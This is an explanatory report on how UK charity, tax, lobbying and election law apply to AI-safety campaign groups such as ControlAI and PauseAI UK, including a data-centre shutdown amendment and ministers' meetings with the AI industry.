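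In their fundraising appeal, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that the group's mission is to avert the risk of extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI), and that to do this "we must secure an international prohibition on its development". Averting human extinction, taken alone, would be about as clear a public benefit as anyone could offer. The difficulty is that the appeal makes a ban the necessary means.

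ControlAI is in much the same position as the anti-abortion group in the Charity Commission's example, since it wants to save lives through a change that only governments can make. It might reply that the ban is only a means to survival. That reply would be stronger if ControlAI had other means, but its leaders believe that nothing less than the ban would be enough.

Between October 2023 and the middle of 2024, ControlAI ran three campaigns, including one against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues argue that vaguer worries about AI lead to weak policies, and they count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting concerns such as job losses or autonomous weapons. Their argument may be sound as campaign strategy, but the narrow focus counts against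 ControlAI in charity law, because a group that also dealt with less extreme dangers could do more work that did not depend on a ban.

Its targets are political as well. ControlAI counts how many lawmakers support its campaign statement, and how many speak or write publicly about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after a briefing, and it tells staff to increase these numbers. The advertising it proposes to buy would teach the public about the danger, but it would also aim to make people remember a ban as the main remedy. The group then asks supporters to contact their lawmakers. On its page about Britain, ControlAI invites people to use its contact tool to call for legislation against superintelligence. A charity with a wider purpose could lawfully do most of this work alongside other activities, but one that did nothing else would probably break the limit on political activity.

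A charity's trustees would also have to justify the campaign's chance of success. In the appeal, ControlAI's leaders put the chance of achieving a ban at roughly 10% on a budget of $50 million a year and roughly 30% on about $500 million, based mostly on gut feeling. The Charity Commission's guidance, CC9, gives the example of trustees committing all of a charity's resources to a political campaign that could bring major benefits and has "a good chance of success". Trustees who accepted the 10% figure could argue, perhaps rightly, that even a small chance of preventing extinction is worth the money, but they would find little in CC9 to support a gamble of that kind.

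These statements are enough to explain why ControlAI is not a charity. A group that described its mission to donors this way would probably not qualify, even if the formal objects in its articles of association used broad charitable wording.

ControlAI does not explain its choice of legal form on its website or in the appeal. The appeal states only that it is "not a registered charity" in the UK, that it is a 501(c)(4) in the United States, and that gifts are not tax deductible. Its reason can only be inferred from its aims and from CC9, in which the Charity Commission observes that some campaigning organisations forgo charitable status so that they can pursue political purposes as they see fit. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy, an American group with the same US form, told donors that being a 501(c)(4) let it have more influence on policy but meant that their gifts were not tax deductible.

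An organisation whose purposes are all charitable is a charity whether or not its founders want it to be, and it generally has to register once its income passes £5,000 a year. If ControlAI's purposes were all charitable, it could not decline the status. It can operate without charity status because it has a political purpose, which would also disqualify it if it applied.

### PauseAI and a research charity compared

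PauseAI UK seeks a pause instead of a permanent ban, and makes a wider range of demands than ControlAI. In *one year of pauseai uk*, the group's director, Miller (2026), describes its main goal as a global pause on AI development, overseen by an international agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. The group also supports other laws, such as one making developers liable for harm. It proposed and helped organise a debate in Parliament, and drafted amendments to a cybersecurity bill.

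Some of its best-known work was not political activity under charity law. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. A charity could have done either if doing so served its purposes, but its trustees would have had to check what the marchers were asking governments to do.

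PauseAI UK has said that it has no registered charity because of its political activity. This common explanation isn't quite right in law, because charities may engage in political activity. The obstacle is the organisation's political purpose, for which the evidence is very clear. It exists, in Miller's words, to turn public concern "into a focused political force", and it wants governments to agree to a pause. Miller also counts it as an advantage that the name contains the main policy demand, since this makes the demand hard to water down.

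Unlike PauseAI UK, the Cooperative AI Foundation has a purpose it could pursue without politics. If governments refused to discuss AI for the next ten years, the foundation could still pay researchers to study cooperation between AI systems. PauseAI UK could still run social events, train volunteers and put pressure on companies, but it would have lost its reason for doing so. This difference in purpose also explains why a research charity can publish a paper in favour of a pause, as long as its researchers reached that view by studying the question and the charity doesn't exist to promote it.

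PauseAI UK's legal form is less clear. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, which draws on the public company register, lists a company limited by guarantee, formed in December 2023, with one director and £557 in current assets. Miller puts the cost of the British operation at about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation behind much of the movement, had paid all of it up to spring 2026. The national chapters are now becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money, so the registered company may not be the body that now accepts donations in Britain.

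The Dutch foundation has held a charitable tax status, known as ANBI, since February 2024. According to PauseAI Global's *Legal Information*, its goal is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI", and its plan for 2026 includes protests, public information, training for volunteers and policy research. That goal is broader than a pause, and much of the plan would count in England as campaigning or education, so the foundation's status does not prove that Dutch law is more generous. An English body with the same goal and plan would have a better case than PauseAI UK, but the Commission would ask how much of the work served the movement's proposal for a treaty.

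PauseAI Global's *Tax-deductible Donations to PauseAI* explains that gifts to the foundation do not qualify for Gift Aid, the British tax relief on donations, despite the foundation's Dutch status. The UK has limited charity tax relief to British charities since April 2024. The foundation suggests that British donors give through the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity that can pass money on to charities abroad. Such an intermediary must satisfy itself that the money will go on charitable work, so donors cannot rely on it to fund every kind of campaigning.

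### Legal forms for groups that are not charities

A campaign with staff usually sets up a company limited by guarantee, which can sign contracts, rent an office and employ people in its own name. Its members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it goes bust, and are not otherwise liable for its debts. Many charities are also companies limited by guarantee, so you can't tell from the form whether a group is a charity. The form does not automatically prevent members from taking profits, so non-profit groups add a clause to their articles that forbids it.

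Such a company can spend all its money and time on changing the law. Trustees don't have to certify that its lobbying serves a charitable purpose, and charity law does not stop it from supporting a candidate, although election law may regulate what it spends on that support. Its directors still owe duties to the company, and it has to file accounts. It generally pays no corporation tax on donations, but it does on investment income and trading profits, much of which could be tax-free for a charity.

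A small local group, such as one of the "Citizens Chapters" that ControlAI promotes or a local PauseAI group, may not need a company. People who agree on a common aim and some rules can form an unincorporated association, which requires no registration and costs nothing to set up. This would suit volunteers who hire halls and write to MPs. But an association has no legal existence apart from its members, so if it breaks a lease or libels an AI company, committee members may have to pay personally.

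A community interest company is the wrong form for most political campaigns. Parliament created the form in 2004 for businesses that serve a community, such as a village shop or a training provider. An asset lock keeps the company's property committed to community benefit. The company cannot be a charity and gets no charity tax relief. To register, it must show that a reasonable person might consider its activities to be for the benefit of the community.

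Under the Community Interest Company Regulations 2005, political work does not count as a benefit to the community for that test. Political work includes promoting or opposing a change in the law, in Britain or elsewhere, or in a public authority's policy, as well as supporting a political party or trying to influence voters. The exception is political work that is incidental to other activities that benefit the community, so a company that taught small businesses to use AI safely could respond to a government consultation on AI.

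ControlAI could not do its present work as a community interest company. The regulations bar political campaigning organisations and their subsidiaries, so ControlAI could not own a community interest company that ran training courses either. A campaign whose purpose stops it from being a charity would usually fail this test too, and passing would not bring it any tax relief.

### A charity with a campaigning partner

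Some organisations split their work between a charity and a non-charitable company, which the Charity Commission calls a legitimate option. The charity can do research and education and receive tax-relieved donations for that work, while the company lobbies without the limits that apply to charities.

The Global Warming Policy Foundation did this after its dispute with the Commission. In 2014 it announced a separate company, the Global Warming Policy Forum, to campaign on climate policy while the foundation kept its charitable status. The company later took the name Net Zero Watch. At first the two bodies had the same initials, which probably made it harder for the public to tell which one was speaking.

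The split did not make one-sided education charitable. The foundation still had to meet the standard that the Commission had found it was failing to meet, and the new company only gave the foundation's campaigners somewhere else to work. The same standard would apply to an AI safety group that set up a charity and a separate company. The charity might publish a balanced guide to the risks of superintelligence, and the company might use the guide to argue for a ban. But if the charity produced only the arguments that the company needed, it would be helping the company's political purpose.

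In 2019 the Charity Commission published guidance for charities with close links to non-charities. Trustees have to make decisions in the charity's interest alone, manage conflicts of interest, and keep the charity's identity distinct from its partner's. A director of the campaigning company may also be a trustee, but should not decide for both sides when the two bodies negotiate. The two bodies may share staff and offices if each pays its fair share. For example, if an employee spent three days a week lobbying and two on public education, the charity could pay for the two days of public education.

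Running a pair of organisations requires two boards and two sets of accounts, so it makes sense mainly for a group with a lot of charitable work. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year in total and might find the overheads too high. ControlAI is bigger, but it would first have to find enough charitable work that did not depend on a ban.

### What a £100,000 gift loses

Miotti and colleagues ask individual donors to get in touch if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, and ControlAI is not set up to accept less. A £100,000 gift from a British donor is therefore a reasonable example of what ControlAI gives up by not being a charity.

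Gift Aid treats a donation as what is left after the donor has paid income tax at the basic rate of 20%. A gift of £100,000 is what remains of £125,000 after 20% tax, so a charity can reclaim £25,000 from the government. The donor must have paid at least that much UK income tax or capital gains tax in the year. Donors who pay a higher rate can claim the difference between their own rate and 20%, calculated on the full £125,000. Someone whose top rate is 45% can claim 25%, or £31,250.

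| | Gift to a charity | Gift to ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Donor hands over | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Recipient reclaims in Gift Aid | £25,000 | £0 |
| Recipient can spend | £125,000 | £100,000 |
| Donor gets back in tax relief | £31,250 | £0 |
| Final cost to donor | £68,750 | £100,000 |

These figures assume the donor has enough income taxed at 45% to get the full relief, which means an income of roughly £250,000 or more. A donor whose top rate is 40% would get back £25,000, so the donation would cost them £75,000.

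The gap is larger if the final cost to the donor stays the same. A 45% taxpayer willing to end up £100,000 worse off could give a charity about £145,500. Gift Aid would raise this to about £181,800, and the donor would get back about £45,500 in tax relief. ControlAI would receive £100,000 from the same donor, so not being a charity would cost it almost £82,000.

Other taxes can add to the difference. Someone who gives listed shares to a charity gets income tax relief on their value and pays no capital gains tax on their growth, but may owe tax if they give the same shares to an ordinary company. This could matter for donors whose money comes from technology shares. Gifts to charities are also exempt from inheritance tax, while a lifetime gift to a company can use up part of the donor's £325,000 allowance, and very large gifts may incur tax at 20% immediately.

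How much a campaign loses by not being a charity depends on its donors, because Gift Aid applies only to gifts from individuals who pay UK tax. If British taxpayers gave all of PauseAI UK's £100,000 a year, charitable status would bring in another £25,000. Gift Aid would add nothing to money from abroad or from foundations, so a campaign with mostly American money would lose less in British tax relief.

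It might lose more by having less access to foundations. A charitable foundation can spend money only on charitable purposes, so it cannot give a campaign for a ban £100,000 to spend however the campaign likes. Many foundations fund only registered charities, which saves them from checking every project in detail. A few British funders have avoided the problem by not being charities themselves. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, for instance, pays tax on its income and is free to fund political work.

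It is unclear how much legal form explains the shortage of money for AI campaigns. In *stop donating to ai safety research*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor accepted that American 501(c)(4)s are at a structural disadvantage in fundraising but doubted that this was the main cause. The contributor argued that large funders had mostly avoided AI risk advocacy of any kind, so groups that could receive tax-deductible gifts were short of money too. If so, charitable status would make each gift to a campaign worth more but might not attract many new donors.

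### When a charity may fund a campaign group

Under Charity Commission guidance, a charity can give money to an organisation that is not a charity only if the grant pays for something that furthers the charity's own purposes and benefits the public. The trustees should check the recipient before making the grant. They should also restrict the money to the agreed work, usually in a written agreement, and monitor how the recipient spends it. The grant can contribute to overheads, but only to the share that the agreed work requires.

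Suppose a charity for public safety wanted to give Backstop £30,000 for a study of how hospitals should prepare for AI failures. The agreement could require Backstop to publish the study and return any unspent money. The grant could cover a fair share of the rent and of the salary of the researcher's line manager, but not the fundraising team or advertisements for candidates who had pledged to support a ban. If Backstop used the study to lobby for a ban at its own expense, the grant could still be proper, provided the study was useful in itself and had not been written to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

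A charity can also make grants for political activity. One that could lawfully lobby for better AI safety testing could pay a non-charity to do that lobbying, if the trustees had good reason to think it would serve the charity's purposes. The usual limits would still apply, so a charity could not fund a company to do work that the charity could not do itself.

The Commission has gone too far in policing such grants at least once. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, which is separate from the non-charitable Reform Trust, had funded Cage, a non-charitable group that campaigned against counter-terrorism policies. In 2015 the Commission pressed the trust to promise never to fund Cage again. Cage challenged this in the High Court, where the Commission accepted that it had no power to make trustees give up their discretion over future grants. Trustees can therefore fund an unpopular campaign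 group if the work they fund is charitable, but they should expect to show their reasoning.

ControlAI could apply for grants on these terms, perhaps for research on how a country might safely shut down data centres in an emergency. Most of its budget would be harder to fund this way, because its leaders want money to brief lawmakers, advertise and mobilise supporters, all to win a ban. A charity could pay for such work only if it served one of the charity's own wider purposes.

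## Lobbying ministers and Parliament in the UK

Any campaign, whether or not it is a charity, may ask ministers and MPs for a new law. The public can find out about this lobbying only in some cases, depending on who lobbied and whom they approached. The UK's lobbying register covers only consultants who contact the most senior people in government for paying clients, so it doesn't cover most of ControlAI's work in Westminster.

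### Who counts as a consultant lobbyist

The *Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014* created the register of consultant lobbyists. In brief, consultant lobbying is personal contact with a minister or permanent secretary by a VAT-registered person or firm on behalf of a paying client. The contact must be about government business, including legislation, policy, contracts, grants and licences.

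The Act treats the holders of eight other posts like permanent secretaries, including the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whom an AI campaign might well want to meet. It does not cover special advisers (ministers' political aides) or any more junior civil servants.

The Act does not cover a campaign's own staff, because they speak for their employer rather than a client. Transparency International UK explains that Parliament meant people to read the register alongside the government's lists of ministers' meetings. If a minister meets a Google employee, the list already shows whose interests that person represents, but if the minister meets a public affairs firm, the list may name only the firm, and the register supplies the names of its clients.

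The Act also does not cover contact with backbench MPs and peers, so a firm could take money to brief every backbencher in the Commons without registering. *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, 2025) explains which contacts count under the Act.

| What a paid consultant does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Emails a minister's own address, where an aide opens the message | Yes |
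| Writes to a special adviser or to the department | No |
| Meets a minister by chance at a party conference and argues the client's case | Yes |
| Forwards the client's letter to a minister with a covering note | Yes |
| Drafts a letter that the client then sends alone | No |
| Briefs a backbench MP | No |

Charities and other non-profits have no general exemption from registration. A narrow exception covers businesses whose lobbying is only incidental to their other work, but most lawyers and accountants who contact ministers for clients have to register.

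Research funding is a harder case. Suppose an American foundation pays a London think tank for a report on AI safety testing, and the think tank presents the report to the technology secretary. If the foundation controlled the conclusions and expected the report to reach a minister, the think tank was probably lobbying for a client. If the think tank was free to reach its own conclusions, it was expressing its own views and probably doesn't have to register. A clause in the grant agreement guaranteeing its independence would be good evidence of that freedom. Similar reasoning should keep ControlAI off the register, because its staff argue for the organisation's own position, even though its donors give money partly for lobbying.

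Registered firms publish their directors' names, their address and any code of conduct they follow. Within 14 days of the end of each quarter, they also name the clients they lobbied for or took money to lobby for. They don't have to disclose which ministers they contacted, what they asked for or how often they made contact.

The Registrar checks these returns against ministers' published meetings and can impose a civil penalty of up to £7,500 or refer a case for prosecution. If a firm lobbies without registering, both the firm and the person who lobbied commit an offence.

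### Meetings, interests and all-party groups

Government departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The lists cover meetings with in-house staff, so a meeting between ControlAI and the technology secretary should appear there. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026), finding out who is lobbying the government means searching dozens of websites and hundreds of spreadsheets, and the descriptions are often vague and late. Special advisers have to declare only their meetings with media executives.

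MPs have to publish their financial interests but not their meetings. They must register paid work, larger donations, and gifts and foreign trips worth more than £300. If an AI safety group flew an MP to San Francisco to meet researchers, the MP would have to register the trip, but they would not have to register a free briefing in their office.

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject or a country. Outside organisations often run their secretariats, which gives them regular contact with the politicians most interested in the subject. Under Parliament's rules, a group must register financial benefits and secretariat support worth more than £1,500 a year from any one source. Since 2024 a group may not accept a secretariat that a foreign government provides or pays for. An American foundation could still pay for one if the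 group declared the support.

Many of the people consulted for *The Rycroft Review* (Rycroft, 2026), an official inquiry into foreign money in British politics, asked whether the tighter rules go far enough to show who is behind these groups.

An APPG's secretariat can also be a consultant lobbyist. Suppose Backstop, the invented group that wants a ban on superintelligence, pays a VAT-registered firm to run an APPG on AI risk. If the firm sends the APPG's letter to a minister, it must register and name both the APPG and Backstop as clients. If the firm drafts the letter but the MP who chairs the APPG sends it, with no sign of the firm's involvement, nobody has to register.

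### Scotland's wider register

The Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016 covers lobbying by employees as well as consultants, and of backbenchers as well as ministers. Since March 2018, an organisation has had to register if someone it pays speaks on its behalf, face to face, with a member of the Scottish Parliament (MSP) to influence a decision. The same applies to conversations with Scottish ministers, their special advisers and the Scottish Government's permanent secretary. Video calls count as face to face, but letters, emails and ordinary phone calls do not.

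Each entry in the Scottish register gives the date, place and purpose of the conversation and the people involved. Consultants have to publish much less in London, but a campaign that relied on email could avoid the Scottish register entirely.

Organisations with fewer than ten full-time equivalent employees are exempt from registering, unless they exist mainly to represent other people's interests or are lobbying for someone else. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026, so it could have met MSPs without registering only while it had nine. All of an employer's staff count towards the limit, so it makes no difference that only about three of them worked on British politicians.

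ControlAI has a separate American organisation, so it may matter which body employed the staff working in North America. If the American one did, the British company could have had fewer than ten employees even when the two together had more. A growing campaign therefore needs to check its headcount before each round of meetings in Edinburgh.

### ControlAI's record in Parliament

The most detailed count of ControlAI's parliamentary work is in a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. They took their figures from ControlAI's publications and staff, so the figures are in effect ControlAI's own. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The two writers disclose all this and invite criticism.

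ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching British politicians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026 it reported 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did this work, in more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, 48.5% later signed its statement.

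If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who had not yet signed, about 78 politicians would have signed after a briefing. More than a third of the 125 signatories therefore seem to have signed without one. The authors credit constituents' emails with only 5 to 10 signatures, so most of the others presumably needed little persuading.

Later figures are less exact. ControlAI's page on its British work gives only rounded totals, such as more than 150 parliamentarians briefed. The September 2026 letter supporting its bill to ban superintelligence had more than 70 signatures from MPs and peers, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had backed binding regulation by May. People who support regulating powerful AI may not support a ban.

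lgonza's comparison covers eight other campaigns and puts ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The ranking depends on what is counted. ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in about 12. The Pledge had big advantages, including a poll showing 61% public support for a referendum before it began, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024.

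Recruiting supporters is also easier than changing the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the law three and a half years after the campaign began.

### What became of the AI shutdown amendment

ControlAI came closest to changing the law with new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the superintelligence bill, drafted the clause with ControlAI's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

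The text, which ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State a "last-resort" power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. It defined an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. The Secretary of State would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

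The Commons held its final debate on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected another new clause, on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, which suggests that a clause had little chance without government support. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were still asking for a shutdown power in September, so MPs evidently had not added one either.

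The government rejected the idea that month, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is reasonable for a model running abroad, but weaker if the emergency comes from a system in a British data centre, one of the cases the MPs wrote NC12 to cover.

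On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). ControlAI had helped put a shutdown power on Parliament's agenda, but had not persuaded ministers to accept one.

### How often ministers meet the AI industry

lgonza and the co-author also counted how often ministers met the AI industry. They used ministers' published meetings and the consultant lobbyist register from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings for the industry and its allies, against about one for ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, accounted for 314 of the 530, about five a week, and had none with ControlAI. Twelve AI organisations also had lobbying firms on the register,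 including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon with three firms each.

Comparing 530 meetings with one is unfair, because the 530 were spread across more than 50 organisations, an average of about ten each, while the one was held by a single small group. The authors also note that ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers while companies concentrate on ministers, and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Many of the meetings may have been about investment or public contracts, with no discussion of safety rules.

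The balance within the science department is a better measure of unequal access because it doesn't depend on ControlAI's choice of whom to lobby. The paper counts 8.7 industry voices there for every one from outside industry. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups together. At that 8.7 ratio, however, 28 non-industry meetings would imply about 244 with industry, not 314, so the paper may classify some meetings differently.

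The true number of contacts is certainly higher, because the public records omit most informal conversations and almost all meetings with special advisers.

### The case for a wider register

The Ethics and Integrity Commission, an independent body that advises on standards in public life, proposed a much wider register on 9 July 2026. Everyone who lobbies the government would have to join, including in-house staff, organisations not registered for VAT and those for whom lobbying is incidental. The register would also cover contacts with special advisers and with civil servants down to the rank of director. Lobbyists would report their meetings, their aims and their funding on a digital platform, which would combine this information with the government's own records. The commission suggested raising the maximum penalty to £75,000.

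Supporters of reform argue that the register misses nearly all lobbying. Phil Brickell, a Labour MP writing in Geoghegan's *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (2026), cites research by Transparency International UK that at most 4% of the organisations in ministers' meeting records appear on it. Other campaigners give 4% as the share of lobbyists who are consultants, which is a different measure. Both figures support the view that the register is narrow, but neither measures how much influence goes unrecorded, because ministers' meeting records already name many of the organisations missing from the register.

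That overlap is also the best argument against a wider register. If the government published its own meetings quickly and in useful detail, people could see most in-house lobbying of ministers without thousands of organisations having to report it again. But officials and special advisers often shape a policy before a minister sees it, and few of their meetings are public.

A wider register would also burden small groups more, in proportion, than large companies. The commission proposes lower fees for small organisations, but a campaign with three people on parliamentary work would still have to spend some of their time logging contacts, while a technology company can give the job to its compliance staff. Requiring groups to disclose their funding might also put off some donors who value privacy. Spotlight on Corruption points out that Scotland already makes non-profits register, but Scotland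 exempts small employers, including many of the groups that would find registration hardest.

The commission's proposal would change less for ControlAI than for the AI companies it opposes, which concentrate on ministers and so would have far more to report. ControlAI would have to disclose its funding and register its occasional contacts with ministers and senior officials. Its briefings of backbenchers, which make up most of its work, would stay off the register because the proposal covers only lobbying of the government. Spotlight on Corruption wants Parliament to consider also covering lobbying of opposition leaders and frontbench spokespeople.

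The main proposal on lobbying in the Rycroft review, published in March 2026, was to end the VAT exemption for foreign-based lobbyists. The Act applies even when a lobbyist contacts a minister from abroad, but foreign firms don't usually pay British VAT and so seldom have to register. An American AI group that hired a London firm to email the technology secretary would appear on the register as a client, but not if it hired a Washington firm with no British VAT registration. Rycroft also asked the government to consider extending the commission's review to other ways foreign money might enter politics, but took no position on whether the Act should cover in-house staff or contacts with MPs.

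The government responded in July in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026). It accepted all of Rycroft's recommendations in principle but promised little on lobbying. It agreed that the VAT condition had accidentally exempted foreign lobbyists, and said that the Cabinet Office was considering reform but that there was no time to widen the commission's review. Brickell wrote on 24 November, the day before a Commons debate on lobbying, that the government had still not responded to the commission's proposals.

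## UK election law: when issue campaigning becomes regulated spending

The Electoral Commission regulates some of the money that groups spend on reaching voters, but it does not regulate their lobbying of MPs. Part 6 of the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 limits what non-party campaigners may spend before a general election, restricts who may fund that spending and requires bigger spenders to publish accounts. A 2014 Act extended these rules to more activities and created the register of consultant lobbyists, and charities still tend to call the rules the Lobbying Act. The Elections Act 2022 lowered the threshold for registration and excluded most foreign campaigners.

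Spending is regulated only if it looks intended to influence votes, pays for an activity on a statutory list, falls within the regulated period and, in most cases, reaches the public. The Directory of Social Change, which publishes advice for charities, stresses that an activity that fails any one of these tests is outside the rules.

The main guide to the tests is the Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a code of practice that Parliament approved. It took effect on 1 December 2023, according to the Legal Education Foundation's *Campaigning Political Activity and Election Guide for Charities* (2023). The code has more legal force than ordinary guidance because a prosecuted campaigner has a defence if it followed the code when deciding whether its spending counted as regulated.

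### The purpose test

The purpose test depends on how spending appears, not on the campaigner's aim. Under the Act, it covers support for a particular party, for parties that take a certain position, and for candidates "who hold (or do not hold) particular opinions". An AI campaign can therefore meet the test without naming anyone, even before the parties have chosen their candidates. Attacks on a candidate also count, because damaging one candidate's prospects helps the others.

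Under the Act, an advertisement meets the test if it could reasonably look like an attempt to influence votes, whatever other purposes it has. This applies even if the group mainly wanted to inform people.

The Electoral Commission weighs four factors, and none is decisive alone. The first is whether the campaign includes an explicit or implied call to vote in a certain way. A campaign without one is unlikely to meet the test. The second is tone, including praise or criticism of a policy that the public closely associates with one party. The third is context and timing, such as how prominent the issue is and how close the election is. The fourth is how a reasonable person would see the activity.

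AI safety has so far not been tied to any one party, which helps campaigners with the second factor. MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored the AI shutdown amendment. This could change without campaigners doing anything. If one party made a ban on superintelligence a central election promise, advertisements for a ban would start to resemble advertisements for that party.

Under the code, a campaign that was already running when an election is announced and continues unchanged is unlikely to count as regulated spending. If the group expands or alters the campaign so that it seems aimed at influencing votes, the costs count from then on.

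A campaign could easily change in this way. ControlAI's online tool helps people write to their MPs, and asking them to do so is not a call to vote for anyone. But once Parliament dissolves for an election, there are no MPs. If ControlAI redirected the tool to candidates and then advertised the names of those who refused to support a ban, this new campaign would probably meet the test.

### Which activities and audiences count

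The statutory list covers five kinds of activity: material for the public, canvassing and market research among the public, press conferences and other media events, transport meant to attract publicity, and public rallies or events. Private meetings with politicians are not on the list, so ControlAI could brief a candidate the day before the election without any regulated spending. Policy research is not listed either, though the cost of turning it into a leaflet might count.

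The Act does not define "the public", so the term has its ordinary meaning. Material counts if a group makes it available to the public or any section of it, but not if it goes only to members or people who signed up to receive it. A video on an open YouTube channel could count, for example, even if the same video in a subscribers' newsletter would not. Rallies count only if anyone can attend, hear or see them. Press conferences and transport arranged for publicity can count even if they are not open to the public.

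The costs of a regulated activity include printing, advertising space, building and hosting a website, buying data to target voters, and paying an agency to analyse social media. If a group paid an online creator for a video that met the purpose test, that fee would also count.

Groups include VAT in their regulated spending, even if they can reclaim it. They also count staff time spent on regulated activity, but only those overheads that rise because of it. Volunteers' unpaid time is exempt, and so are the costs of security at a rally and translation between English and Welsh. Editorial coverage in newspapers and on licensed broadcasters is also exempt, so an AI researcher can give them election interviews without the coverage counting as spending.

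Free or discounted help can count as campaign spending at its normal price. If a design agency gives a campaign a discount of more than 10% and the saving is worth more than £200, the campaign must count the saving as its own spending. A saving of more than £500 is also a donation, so the agency must be a lawful donor.

### A period that can start before anyone knows it

A prime minister can call a general election at short notice, so much of the 365-day regulated period can be over before campaigners know it has begun. When Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024 for 4 July, more than ten months of the regulated period had already passed.

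The code softens this by judging earlier spending as it would have looked at the time, so an advertisement about AI that ran when no election was expected is unlikely to count later. However, the relevant elections include local ones. Suppose a group spent £12,000 in April asking people to vote for councillors who opposed a new AI data centre, and the prime minister then called a general election for October. The April spending could count towards the general election's limits, even though nobody was thinking of a general election at the time.

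Groups also have to count earlier spending on things they use during the regulated period, such as leaflets printed two years before. The next general election must take place by mid-August 2029, so its regulated period will begin by August 2028.

The regulated period for a Northern Ireland Assembly election is normally four months. Scottish Parliament and Welsh Senedd elections have their own regulated periods, and the code applies to these periods only when they overlap with the regulated period for a UK general election.

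### Thresholds, limits and reports

A campaigner's duties increase with its regulated spending. These are the thresholds for a UK general election.

| Regulated spending | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Up to £700 | Nothing; anyone may spend this, including foreign groups |
| £700 to £10,000 | The campaigner must belong to an eligible UK category |
| Over £10,000 across the UK | It must first notify the Electoral Commission, which puts it on a public register |
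| Over £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland | It must also report its spending and donations |
| Over £250,000 | An auditor must check its spending return |

A campaign company registers by giving its directors' names and appointing a "responsible person", who is legally accountable for its compliance. Registration lapses unless the group renews it each year. A group that expects to stay under the reporting thresholds can declare this when it registers and not have to file the reports, but exceeding the thresholds after making the declaration is an offence.

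Spending returns are due within three months of the end of the regulated period, or six if the group has spent more than £250,000. Campaigners above the reporting thresholds also report donations quarterly once a parliament is four years old. Between dissolution and polling day, they have to file weekly reports of any donation above £7,500.

The regulated spending limit for a fully registered campaigner is about £700,000 across the UK, according to the law firm Stone King (2024). *New spending limits for non-party campaigners*, by the law firm Bates Wells, describes this as almost double the previous limit, which had not changed since 2009. The new limits took effect in January 2024.

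The limit for a single constituency is much lower, to stop a rich campaigner from concentrating its money on a few close contests. It is 0.05% of what a political party can spend if it contests all 650 constituencies. A party can spend £54,010 per constituency, according to Erskine May's *Election campaigns*, or about £35.1 million in total, so a non-party campaigner's limit in one constituency is roughly £17,550. Lower limits also apply to a campaigner that promotes only one party without that party's written permission.

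An organisation that exceeds a spending limit commits a criminal offence. So does the person who authorised the spending, if they knew or should have known that it would exceed the limit.

### Foreign campaigners and permissible donors

Since November 2022, only certain categories of campaigner may spend more than £700 on regulated activity before a UK general election. These include UK residents, people on a UK electoral register, UK companies, trade unions, charitable incorporated organisations and UK-based unincorporated associations. An association made up entirely of British voters living abroad may spend up to £10,000 but cannot register to spend more. The latest version of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* also applies a £700 limit to Senedd and Scottish Parliament elections.

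ControlAI's British company could therefore register and spend up to the full limits, but its American sister organisation could spend only £700 of its own money. This limit applies only to regulated activity, so the American organisation could still pay for a British advertisement about extinction that made no appeal to voters.

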